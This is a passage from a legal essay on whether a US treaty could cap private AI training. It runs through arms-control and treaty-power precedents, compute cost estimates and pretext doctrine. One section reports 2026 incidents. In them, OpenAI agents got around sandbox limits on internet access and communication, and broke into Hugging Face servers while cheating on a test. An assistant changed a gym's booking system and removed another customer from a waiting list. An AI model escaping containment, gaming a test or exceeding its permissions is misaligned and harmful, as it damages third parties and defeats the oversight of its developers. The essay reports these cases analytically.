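A challenger could object that an AI treaty would forbid too much. The biological and chemical weapons conventions leave a large peaceful industry alone because their prohibitions depend largely on purpose. A company may handle dangerous germs to make a vaccine, and a factory may use toxic chemicals to make pesticides. A cap on training would apply whatever the model is for. The government would answer that a chemical's purpose is fairly easy to judge from its type and quantity, whereas a company that trains a general-purpose model may not know everything the model can do, and other people may later put it to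 different uses. If that is right, a ban that ignored purpose would be a reasonable way to control the danger. But it would still go further than either convention, and its nearest precedent is a plan that no country carried out.

### The plan for atomic energy

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger world security, beginning with uranium mining. The plan also included licensing of all other atomic activities and international inspections to find violations, according to a later summary in Time. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had. *Atomic Energy Control*, a 1948 address published in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, describes the plan as a proposal for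 a multilateral treaty.

Private Americans therefore could not have run a uranium enrichment plant or a large reactor of the dangerous kind, even to generate electricity for sale at home. They could have done safer work, such as medical research with radioactive materials, under a license. This arrangement closely resembles the exclusive project. In both, governments conclude that a technology is too dangerous for private firms or separate nations to develop but too valuable to abandon, so they reserve it to a body they run together. The planners also faced the problem that compute caps are meant to solve. The same fuel and many of the same plants could serve a power station or a bomb, so a ban on weapons work alone would have been easy to evade.

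An exclusive AI project would close laboratories at some of the country's most valuable companies, whereas the Baruch plan had no private atomic industry to close. In August 1946, before anyone had agreed to the plan, Congress used an ordinary statute, the Atomic Energy Act, to make the federal government the owner of all fissionable material in the country. An international authority would mostly have taken over this existing federal monopoly. Congress also prepared for an agreement by providing that the Act would give way to any later atomic energy treaty that conflicted with it.

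The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan's inspection system, and the parties never adopted the plan, so no court had a chance to rule on it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it an early and serious attempt whose failure led to the nuclear arms race. The plan shows that the American government thought it could agree to such a treaty, but it is not evidence of what judges would have decided.

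That opinion had begun to form before the bomb, when the State Department changed its mind about arms manufacturing in 1932. According to *International Control of the Atomic Bomb*, an article written soon after the war, American representatives sat on a Geneva committee that in 1935 accepted in principle a draft on the manufacture of and trade in arms. Under that draft, each country would have supervised its own manufacturers, and an international body would have inspected them on the spot when needed.

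### What lawyers said about disarmament

Henkin gave the constitutional questions book-length treatment in *Arms Control and Inspection in American Law* (1958). He imagined a treaty under which the United States would control private manufacture and possession of certain arms and admit international inspectors. According to Stein (1961), who reviewed the book, Henkin rejected any doubt that the United States could make such an agreement. He also found that neither the reserved powers of the states nor the right to property stood in the way. He expected that arms control would burden the ordinary citizen no more than the existing controls on "narcotics, or liquor, or firearms, or filled milk". (Filled milk is skimmed milk with added vegetable fat, which Congress had banned from interstate commerce in 1923.)

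Henkin saw more difficulty in enforcement methods. He thought that searching a home without a warrant might require a constitutional amendment, though he did not consider such searches necessary. He also advised against treaties that would give an international body direct authority over American citizens, where they could be avoided. He thought it simpler for the United States to answer to the international body and for the federal government to regulate its own people.

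His advice fits the reciprocal cap, in which each government bans training by its own companies. It is less reassuring about the exclusive project, and would have been less reassuring about the Baruch plan, because both depend on an international body that does more than inspect. Such a body might still avoid most of the difficulty if it only ran its own laboratory and left Congress to punish Americans who trained models elsewhere.

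By 1965, the United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The American outline would have required every party to pass laws imposing duties on individuals and organizations, with penalties for violations. In *Individual Responsibility under a Disarmament Agreement in American Law*, Partan (1965) asked whether the treaty power covers a ban on the manufacture, sale, possession and use of arms, and concluded that no court could be expected to rule that it does not. He relied heavily on past practice. The United States had agreed with Britain to limit warships on the Great Lakes in 1817, had accepted limits on its navy in 1922, and had joined the treaty against most nuclear tests in 1963. Every President since the Second World War had sought some kind of arms control.

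These examples show that arms control is a normal subject for treaties. They are less useful on private conduct, because the two naval agreements restrained governments, and the test ban mostly did too. To extend the test ban to private conduct, Partan argued that if the treaty is valid, Congress can apply it to individuals under Missouri v. Holland. This should convince anyone who accepts Holland's second holding. Under Justice Scalia's position in Bond, Congress would have to find authority for each private duty in its other powers.

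Partan also pointed out that federal law already forbade or limited dealings in narcotics, nuclear materials and several other products, and that the government compensated owners only if it took their property for public use. On this reasoning, the company in Texas would probably get no payment for a canceled training run, although it might if the government took its chips.

His real doubts came from the Constitution's provisions on state militias and the right to bear arms. He thought these might give the states, and through them individuals, a right to keep some weapons, and he recommended amending the Constitution to remove the uncertainty. An AI treaty would not raise that problem, and the closest equivalent objection is that publishing research or writing software is protected speech.

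Both writers assumed that their treaty dealt with weapons. The company would say that a language model sold to accountants is not a weapon. The best answer to this is the Baruch plan, which would have covered peaceful atomic energy as well, but that plan was never adopted.

### Rulings by the courts of appeals

Federal appeals courts have since decided several cases about treaties on crime. In United States v. Lue (1998), the defendants had tried to kidnap a man in New York for ransom. Prosecutors charged them under the Hostage Taking Act, which Congress passed in 1984 to carry out an international convention. One defendant, Chen De Yian, argued that the convention exceeded the treaty power because it regulated purely domestic matters, which is the same argument the company in Texas would make.

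The Second Circuit rejected the argument that the hostage-taking convention exceeded the treaty power, wherever the outer limit of that power might be. The court reasoned that hostage-taking seriously concerned many nations because terrorists used it, and that the convention dealt at least partly with how countries treat foreigners on their soil, which has always been a subject of diplomacy. The decision is valuable because the court examined the treaty's subject and asked whether nations were concerned about it, which is closer to a test of international concern than to a requirement that something cross a border.

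But the court did not have to decide whether a treaty can govern what Americans do among themselves at home. The Act generally does not apply to a kidnapping inside the United States if all the kidnappers and victims are Americans who are found in the country, unless the kidnappers are trying to coerce the federal government. A statute enforcing an AI treaty, by contrast, would mainly target American companies working in America.

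Two more decisions on the Hostage Taking Act came after Bond, both in 2018. In United States v. Mikhel, the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions of two men from the former Soviet Union who had kidnapped and murdered people in California. In United States v. Noel, the Eleventh Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who took part in kidnapping an American in Haiti. Both courts treated Missouri v. Holland as still binding because the majority in Bond had left it alone. A lower court would therefore probably apply Holland to an AI statute, although both of these cases had an obvious foreign element. It remains unclear what the Supreme Court would do if it took up the question it avoided in 2014.

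In United States v. Park (2019), prosecutors charged an American living in Vietnam with sexually abusing a child there. The trial court dismissed the case, partly because the treaty the government relied on, a protocol to the UN children's rights convention, deals mainly with the sale of children, child prostitution and child pornography, while the charge did not depend on any payment. The D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that Congress could rationally conclude that punishing unpaid abuse would help suppress the trade the treaty covers.

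*Park* mainly concerned how closely a statute must match a treaty. The decision resembles *Stutz* on that point, and together they suggest that Congress could go somewhat beyond the text of an AI treaty if the extra rules made the main ban work better. But the defendant in *Park* acted in another country and harmed a child there. The court did not decide whether a treaty could reach the same kind of conduct between Americans in Ohio.

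The appellate cases favor the government on Congress's power and its freedom to choose its methods. Lue is the most helpful to the government on what subjects a treaty may cover, but it concerned a statute that largely exempts domestic crimes.

### Labor and human rights

Treaties on labor conditions and human rights are the hardest to fit within a subject-matter limit, because they often deal with how a country treats its own people. In 1938 the United States ratified several International Labor Organization conventions on sailors' working conditions. In Warren v. United States (1951), the Supreme Court applied one of them to an American seaman who had been injured on shore leave in Naples and wanted his employer to pay for his care. The dispute was between an American worker and the federal government, which owned the ship, but no Justice suggested that this was an improper subject for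 a treaty. However, shipping is an international business and the law of the sea had always been federal, so the case offers little guidance on whether a treaty can regulate factories or data centers inside the United States.

Henkin thought regulating factories was no different in principle, since governments had accepted after the First World War that labor conditions in one country affect wages and prices in others. A country that shortened its working day might lose business to one that did not. An AI race has the same structure, because each side hesitates to slow down unless its rival does too. But almost every industry has this kind of competition. If it is enough to make a subject international, very little remains domestic, so the government would do better to defend an AI treaty by pointing to the danger of AI than to the competition.

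Human rights treaties caused a sharper dispute. Testifying against the Bricker Amendment in April 1953, Attorney General Herbert Brownell said he wholly disagreed with those who would exclude domestic matters from the treaty power (Brownell 1953). But he also said that the federal system did not contemplate treaties on exclusively domestic matters. He complained that the executive branch had spent years negotiating such treaties, and credited Senator Bricker with helping to stop the practice. These statements are consistent if Brownell thought the limit existed but that Presidents and senators should enforce it, rather than judges or a new amendment.

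The Senate received the Genocide Convention in 1949 and had still not consented to it when Henkin wrote in 1968. By then the American Bar Association was arguing that Americans' human rights were a domestic matter on which the Constitution forbade treaties. Henkin replied that the mistreatment of minorities had helped cause wars, and that nations had made treaties on the subject since 1919. He also claimed that the Senate had never rejected a treaty on the ground that its subject was constitutionally improper. If he was right, the delay reflected political resistance at least as much as settled constitutional doctrine.

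The United States eventually joined several of these treaties, including the Genocide Convention in 1988 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992. The statute that implements the Genocide Convention applies even when an American commits the crime against other Americans inside the United States. This makes it an unusually clear example of Congress using a treaty to regulate purely domestic conduct, although no prosecution appears to have tested it. A court that accepted the statute would find it hard to say that a treaty can never reach such conduct.

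The covenant is weaker evidence. The Senate declared it not self-executing and added an understanding that the states would carry out the parts within their own authority. The United States mostly promised to keep doing what its law already required, so nobody had much reason to challenge the covenant's subject. An AI treaty could not avoid a challenge this way, since its purpose would be to stop something that American law now allows.

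### How frontier training compares

The precedents differ on facts that matter under the competing tests. Under Thomas's reading of Holland, it matters whether something crosses a border. Golove and Henkin would look at whether other countries will restrain themselves only if the United States does. A treaty connected with weapons is closer to the arms control agreements that nearly everyone accepts. It also matters whether states have traditionally regulated the conduct, because Alito was worried that Bond's prosecution reached conduct of that kind.

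| Subject | Does it cross borders? | Does foreign restraint depend on US restraint? | Is it related to weapons? | Did states traditionally regulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training | The training need not; the models and their effects can | Probably, among rival AI states | Partly, since the same model can have civilian and military uses | They regulate business generally, but have no long tradition of regulating training |
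| Migratory birds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Narcotics | The drugs do; a poppy field does not | Partly, since production can move to the country with the weakest rules | No | Yes, alongside federal tax and import laws |
| Chemical weapons | They can, but a stockpile may stay at home | Yes | Yes | Ordinary poisonings, yes; military weapons, no |
| Atomic energy | Materials and fallout can; a plant does not | Yes | Yes, alongside peaceful uses | No, federal control came first |
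| Labor standards | The goods do; the workplace does not | Partly, because of competition in trade | No | Yes |

Missouri and the poppy growers lost despite a history of state regulation, so that history alone would probably not protect the company in Texas. The regulated activity has not had to cross a border either. The poppies stayed in California, but they might have supplied a drug trade that crossed borders. Frontier training has most in common with atomic energy, where the work happens in one place, the same facility can serve peaceful or military ends, and no country wants to stop alone. That comparison holds only if the danger to other countries is real. If a training run would harm only Americans, labor standards would be the better comparison, and the government would be relying on the precedents that its opponents have always disputed most.

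## Whether private AI training in the United States concerns other nations

The comparison with atomic energy works only if a training run in Texas can endanger people in other countries. A judge hearing the company's suit, or a senator deciding how to vote, would want evidence that it can. For Thomas, the evidence would have to show dealings between nations, while for Henkin or Alito it would be enough to show that other countries have a real stake in what American companies do.

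A ban on training also needs evidence about training, which people often confuse with evidence about later use. Suppose a company trains a model, and a year later a criminal uses it to attack a hospital in France. A rule about who may use the model might have prevented that. But if the model breaks into the hospital's computers while the company is still training or testing it, that rule would apply too late to prevent the attack.

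### Systems that reached other people's computers

Harm from training or testing was mostly a prediction until 2026. The case with the most public detail began inside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May and June the company began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In many of these runs, it gave the AI agents (systems that carry out a task by taking a series of actions on a computer) no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. The agents found ways around both restrictions. One left a message for others on May 12, and another reached the internet on May 26.

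In July OpenAI tested one of the new models, along with others, on very hard hacking problems. It used fewer safeguards than it applies to its products because it wanted to see what the models could do. From July 11 to July 13, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test by finding the answers elsewhere. OpenAI's monitoring detected unusual activity on July 19, and the company traced the attack to its own agents the next day. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which cites Reuters.

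METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, published their own analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to July 13. The account of what happened during training in May and June therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence that a system can cause harm before its release. It is weaker evidence of harm to another country, because Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York. Two other reported incidents had foreign targets. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters broke the story. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) identifies the site as Wikipedia in Germany and dates the breakout to the spring. Australia has also said that an OpenAI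 agent breached a government health data portal, according to VOA. If that agent was in training or testing, an American company's internal work has already led to a breach of a foreign government's computers. If a customer was running it, the breach is evidence about how customers use AI rather than about private development.

A smaller Australian case clearly concerns the use of AI rather than its training. In August 2026 the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), commented on news that an AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes for its user further ahead than allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list. Its developer had finished training the model by then, so the natural remedies are those ASD (2026) had already recommended to organizations, such as limits on what an agent may do and a way to stop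 it.

None of these incidents involved a small academic model. OpenAI says the main model in the Hugging Face attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable systems at the time, so training it almost certainly took far more than 1e24 FLOP. The incidents therefore help the government defend a cap on large training runs but give little support to the wide ban.

### Restraint that depends on a rival

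The government would have a case even if no system had ever escaped. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they explain why a purely American ban could fail to protect Americans. The country would give up its lead, and someone else would soon build the system the ban was meant to prevent.

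China likewise can stop its own companies, but doing so does not protect it from a dangerous system in Texas. Holmes made a similar point in Missouri v. Holland, where he wrote that migratory birds could be protected only by national action in concert with another power. If OpenAI is right that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be able to do what its agents did in July, countries will depend on each other to control more systems.

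As with labor standards, competition alone is not enough, because it would make almost any industry an international concern, so this argument depends on the evidence of danger. But American officials already treat another country's AI as a danger to the United States. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. It would be awkward for the United States to say this and also deny that China could have a legitimate interest in American models.

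Bessent's remedy, though, is the opposite of a treaty cap. His statement shows that the government thinks foreign AI matters, but also that it has so far preferred winning the AI race to negotiating an end to it.

### What governments have discussed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They discussed technological risks and global governance, and China complained about American restrictions on its AI industry, according to 24 Chasa's *Радио Китай*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of a Chinese radio report. Later that year President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, when the two governments agreed to start a regular dialogue. Bessent said at the time that both governments wanted to keep powerful models away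 from non-state actors (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

After Xi visited Washington in September, China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports. Bessent suggested the talks could cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on September 23, the Associated Press reported. Because the Council's main job is international peace and security, the briefing is some evidence that governments see AI as a security matter, although it was not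 a negotiation.

In November Bessent said the new dialogue had begun and he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state news agency). Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi also called for the two countries to work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). On November 20 Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would be or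 when the countries would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Under Henkin's approach, this history is good evidence that AI in general is an international matter, because rival governments are concerned about it and keep meeting to discuss it. It is much weaker evidence that training is an international matter. The known topics of the talks are incidents, weapons, military command and tests before release, and neither government is known to have offered to limit the size of a training run. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

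But even the incident channel might require domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason for a warning would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. A company in Texas might then have to tell Washington about a failed experiment in its own building because China had an interest in knowing. If that duty is a proper subject for a treaty, the fact that training takes place inside the United States cannot by itself determine whether a treaty may cap it.

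### The case that training is domestic

The company could accept all this and still argue that its training run is not what worries foreign governments. The run is a long computation on the company's own chips, and if the company keeps the computers isolated, the immediate result is a file on a disk in Texas. Nobody in China is affected until the system escapes, a thief copies it, or somebody uses it. American companies do most of their large training runs in the United States to make commercial products. Trump said on November 20 that he would not let these companies build data centers abroad.

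Each danger has a narrower remedy than a ban. To prevent escapes, a treaty could require companies to isolate their systems and report failures. OpenAI took roughly this approach after the Hugging Face attack, with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. In early December the White House set deadlines for six companies that had signed an accord on AI safety. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal controls by January 31, 2027, partly to stop models from unexpectedly gaining access to other systems (Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*, citing Reuters). Better security could reduce theft, and each country could regulate the models that its own people use. The company would say that if these rules worked, other nations would have no remaining interest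 in whether it trains a model.

The company would also point out that experts disagree about the catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which only 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Some independent experts' median forecasts of when AI could automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Without the risk of catastrophe, many foreign complaints about American AI look like ordinary complaints about a strong competitor. An expert writing for Scimex, an Australian science news service, said that the real story behind the Hugging Face attack was "economics, geopolitics and governance". The expert also noted the Australian prime minister's warning against outsourcing the country's sovereignty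 to foreign technology companies, a worry that a country could also have about foreign banks or satellites.

Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). His opposition makes a training treaty less likely but has little bearing on whether one would be valid. A treaty can exist only if a President has decided to make it, so if the company cited this statement in its lawsuit, it would be citing a position that the government had abandoned. Trump also did not say that AI was of no concern to other countries. In the same speech he said that it had "some bad elements" that required careful management, and he announced the guardrails with Xi the next day.

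The company's best argument is the one from narrower remedies. Part of the answer is that foreign governments may not be able to check whether those remedies work. Scher and colleagues argue that a cap on large runs is practical to verify because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A Chinese inspector would find it harder to judge whether an American company had isolated a test system properly. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, yet it missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

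The tests in *Bond* also do not require a treaty to use the mildest rule that would work. The poppy growers in *Stutz* lost even though most of them wanted only the seeds. But under Alito's test, a judge might ask which part of an agreement other nations care about. If the parties really wanted secure laboratories and added a training ban for other reasons, the ban could fail that test.

Expert disagreement should help the company less. Countries make treaties about dangers that may never happen, and a 10% chance of extinction would be more than enough reason to negotiate. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safety rules guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. The disagreement matters if the true chance is close to zero, and nobody can reliably measure it. A judge would probably leave that assessment to the President and the Senate, as long as some serious evidence supported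 it.

### What 1e22 and 1e24 FLOP cost

All of this evidence is about powerful systems, so other nations' interest in a training run depends partly on its size. The GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) a run needs equal its total FLOP divided by the operations the chip actually performs per hour.

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 2e15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers, which are fast but imprecise. Training rarely uses a chip's full capacity. At 50% utilization, the chip performs 1e15 operations per second, so a run of 1e22 FLOP takes 1e7 seconds, or about 2,800 GPU-hours. Scher and colleagues assume the same precision and utilization for a newer chip in their cost estimates. A less efficient team might use 16-bit numbers, which halve the peak speed, and achieve only 35% utilization. Rental prices vary, and the table assumes \$3 per GPU-hour.

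| Total FLOP | Precision and utilization | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e22 | 8-bit, 50% | 2,800 | \$8,300 | 2 weeks |
| 1e22 | 16-bit, 35% | 7,900 | \$24,000 | 6 weeks |
| 1e24 | 8-bit, 50% | 278,000 | \$830,000 | 4 years |
| 1e24 | 16-bit, 35% | 794,000 | \$2.4 million | 11 years |

These figures cover one successful run and leave out staff, data and failed attempts, which can cost more than the run itself. On the cheaper assumptions, renting the computing power for a run of 5e26 FLOP, the public estimate for Grok 4, would cost about \$400 million.

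A university group with eight H100s could therefore do a run of 1e22 FLOP in a summer, and a group without its own chips could rent them on a modest research grant. A cap near that level would apply to ordinary academic work, most of which would probably not concern any foreign government. Training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is usually estimated to have taken about 3e23 FLOP, 30 times that level, and it does not seem to have alarmed any foreign government.

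The government's best reply is that small runs will become more powerful as training methods improve, which gives other nations an interest in whether the parties can lower the cap later. This is a better argument for requiring reports or approval for small runs than for banning them now. The argument from mutual restraint is also weaker for small runs, because inspectors who can find thousands of chips in a data center may not find eight in a university basement, and a promise is worth less in a bargain if the other side cannot check it.

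A training run of 1e24 FLOP is too large for most university groups, but a small company can afford one. Other nations have a stronger interest in runs of this size than in smaller ones, because models trained at about this scale were close to the state of the art in 2025. That interest is still weaker than their interest in a system like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

### Which facts meet which test

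The clearest case of international intercourse occurs when an American developer's AI agent enters a foreign computer during training or testing. The agent has crossed a border and interfered with foreign property, which should satisfy even a strict reading of Thomas. But most training runs stay inside the developer's facility, unlike the birds in Missouri v. Holland, which crossed the border every year. Evidence of such intrusions therefore most directly supports duties to isolate systems and report escapes. It supports a ban on training only if companies cannot reliably contain the systems they build.

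Mutual dependence probably also satisfies the intercourse test, at least for large training runs. If each country can protect itself only by getting the other to stop, their exchange of promises is a security bargain of the kind Sedgwick described in 1796. A judge who thought intercourse requires something to move between nations would disagree and treat the same facts as showing only concern.

The possibility that a large system will someday escape, the risk that a thief will copy it, and the warnings of experts all suggest that private training concerns other nations, but they don't show that it involves intercourse with them. The talks between Washington and Beijing are intercourse, since the governments are dealing with each other, but so far they have not dealt with limits on training. Harm from later use of a model also shows concern without intercourse. Selling a model abroad is foreign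 commerce, so a treaty could certainly regulate the sale, but for the earlier training run, the sale shows only that other countries have a stake in what the company is making.

Some facts satisfy neither test. A model's effect on jobs in Ohio is a domestic matter, and a foreign company's wish for a weaker American competitor should not count either. A university training run of 1e22 FLOP that stays on the university's computers satisfies neither test today, unless the government can show that it would help someone get around the larger cap. The company in Texas has a weaker case than the university, because it plans the kind of run that other governments have the most reason to fear.

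## When a treaty is a pretext for domestic regulation

Even if a judge accepts that a training run in Texas can endanger people in other countries, the company could still argue that this danger had nothing to do with why the President made the treaty. It would say that the President wanted to close American laboratories, could not get a bill through Congress, and found a foreign government willing to sign an agreement instead. The nominal treaty fits that description closely, but a challenger could make a similar claim about almost any treaty that changes American law.

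### What counts as pretext

A treaty is a pretext if the President and the Senate made it to obtain a domestic rule and had no real aim of dealing with the other nation. Officials often want a domestic rule for its own sake and also want the other country's promise. Wanting that promise is enough to make the treaty genuine.

People may call a treaty a pretext for any of three reasons. The foreign government may have no stake in the agreement and have signed it as a favor. The American aim may be purely domestic, even if the partner is sincere. For example, a small country might honestly fear American AI while the senators who voted for the treaty cared only about jobs at home. Or Congress may have used a genuine treaty as an excuse for a statute that goes further than the treaty needs. The first two problems count against the treaty itself. If only the statute goes too far, the treaty survives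 and a court can strike down just the excess.

Chief Justice John Marshall gave the classic warning about pretext in McCulloch v. Maryland (1819). The Supreme Court held that Congress could create a national bank, though the Constitution does not mention banks, because a bank was a useful means of carrying out powers the Constitution does list. Marshall added that if Congress passed laws "under the pretext of executing its powers" to achieve ends that the Constitution had not entrusted to the federal government, the Court would have the "painful duty" of saying that such an act was not the law of the land.

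Marshall was writing about statutes, and applying his warning to treaties takes an extra step. A pretext hides a forbidden aim, so there can be no pretext unless some aims are forbidden. For Congress, those are the aims outside its listed powers. The treaty power has no such list, so the forbidden aim has to come from a limit on what treaties are for. Golove and Thomas both recognize such a limit, because neither would allow a treaty whose only purpose is to make rules for Americans. On the widest reading of the Third Restatement, there is no such limit, so an accusation of pretext has no legal force. The company therefore has to win at least part of the argument over subject-matter limits before a pretext claim can succeed.

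The Court has not applied Marshall's warning consistently even to statutes. In 1922 it quoted the passage when it struck down a federal tax on businesses that employed children, because Congress was plainly using the tax to impose the ban that the Court had rejected four years earlier. But in United States v. Darby (1941), it upheld federal wage and hour rules and said that Congress's motives in regulating interstate commerce were a matter for Congress. Judges now rarely strike down a federal economic law because of Congress's ulterior purpose. The company would have to explain why judges should be stricter with treaties, and its best argument is that the House of Representatives does not vote on them.

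### The ready accomplice

In the Supreme Court's Bond decision, Justice Scalia imagined a federal government that wants to take over the law of intestacy, which decides who inherits when someone dies without a will. States control this subject, and Hamilton had cited federal control of it in Federalist No. 33 as an obvious case of overreach. In Scalia's example, the President and the Senate find a foreign state to act as a sham treaty partner, or "ready accomplice".

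They could then write a complete inheritance code into a self-executing treaty, but two thirds of the senators would have to agree on every detail. It would be easier to make a non-self-executing treaty that merely gives Congress something to implement. The senators would need to agree only that they want federal power over inheritance, and Congress could write and rewrite the rules by ordinary majorities.

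A vague treaty is more useful as a pretext than a precise one. If the parties promise only to "regulate advanced AI responsibly", Congress can claim that almost any AI law carries out the treaty. A promise to ban training runs above 1e24 FLOP would justify far fewer laws. The published drafts would be fairly hard to use as pretexts because their numerical caps leave Congress less discretion, though their rules on research are looser.

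Scalia concluded that a treaty can never add to Congress's powers. In his example, the federal government takes over inheritance law by making a treaty with a cooperative foreign country. A narrower rule against treaties used as a pretext for domestic regulation would also prevent that, without affecting genuine agreements between countries.

Henkin replied to the same suspicion in 1959. He wrote that America's treaty promises about how it would treat its own people were not "subterfuges" for making domestic law, because the government made them to get similar promises from other countries.

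Henkin and Scalia were describing different situations, and one can usually tell them apart by asking whether the United States would object if its treaty partner broke its promise. In Scalia's example, the American government would not care if its accomplice ignored the accomplice's own new inheritance rules. But if China secretly trained a model far above an agreed cap, the American government would treat it as an emergency.

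### The Niagara reservation

American courts seem to have come closest to ruling on a domestic provision in a treaty in a dispute over Niagara Falls. In February 1950 the United States and Canada signed a treaty to preserve the beauty of the Falls and use the rest of the river for electric power. It set aside 100,000 cubic feet of water per second for the Falls at some times and 50,000 at others, and divided the rest equally. Each country could decide how to use its half. President Truman told the Senate that the American decision was "entirely a domestic problem", which an agreement with Canada should not try to solve.

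Congress was already arguing over who should develop the American share, and under the Federal Power Act, the Federal Power Commission could have licensed a project before Congress decided. The Senate didn't want the Commission to settle the matter, but it also didn't want to delay the treaty, partly because Canada was short of electricity. It therefore consented with what it called a reservation, which barred anyone from developing the American share until Congress specifically authorized a project. Canada accepted the reservation, saying that its provisions "relate only to the internal application of the Treaty". The Canadian government did not send the treaty back to Parliament, which had approved it without the reservation.

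If the reservation was part of the treaty, the Senate and the President had suspended a federal statute as it applied to the new water, without a vote in the House. The Power Authority of the State of New York tested this by applying for a license to build a project whose cost TIME put at \$600 million. In November 1956 the Commission dismissed the application because it regarded the reservation as part of the treaty and therefore as supreme law.

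In *Power Authority of the State of New York v. Federal Power Commission* (1957), the D.C. Circuit reversed the Commission by two votes to one. Judge David Bazelon compared the treaty to a contract, reasoning that a true reservation changes what the parties owe each other, so the other side must accept it before there is a deal. The Senate's reservation changed nothing between the United States and Canada, because each country could already use its half of the water as it liked. Bazelon concluded that the reservation only expressed the Senate's wishes and that the Federal Power Act still applied.

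He also explained why he preferred this reading. Everyone involved had agreed that the reservation dealt with a purely domestic matter, and no court had ever said that the treaty power extends to such matters without limit. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had said that treaties could not lawfully serve as a "device to circumvent" the constitutional procedures for domestic affairs. Bazelon thought that if the reservation were part of the treaty, it would be invalid on Dulles's view and its validity would be gravely doubtful on Charles Evans Hughes's view. By holding that it was not part of the treaty, he avoided deciding whether it would be a valid use of the treaty power.

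The court said explicitly that it was not deciding the constitutional question, but some accounts made the decision sound bolder than it was. TIME reported that, according to the majority, the reservation did not belong in a treaty, and *International Law*, a case note in the Michigan Law Review, summarized the court as holding that a purely domestic subject was not proper for a reservation. Both fairly describe what the majority seemed to believe.

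Judge Bastian, who dissented, thought the majority had looked at the reservation in isolation. The Senate had attached it to let Canada have the treaty quickly while Congress went on arguing, so it grew out of a real international need. He also found precedents for domestic terms in treaties. In the Webster-Ashburton Treaty of 1842, which settled the border between Maine and Canada, the federal government promised to pay Maine and Massachusetts \$300,000 for accepting the new line. The British negotiator wanted confirmation that his government was not responsible for that promise. Congress paid the money, and nobody questioned whether the promise belonged in a treaty.

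Bastian also argued that Canada might well have cared how the Americans developed their share. Careless construction could have spoiled the Falls, and Canada might have insisted on rules to prevent it. He thought the subject of a provision stays the same whichever side proposes it. The real difference between them was that Bazelon asked whether Canada did have an interest in the provision, while Bastian thought it enough that a country in Canada's position could have one. An AI treaty would nearly always pass Bastian's test, because some country could have an interest in almost any rule about frontier training. Bazelon's question is better for detecting pretext because it is about the actual bargain.

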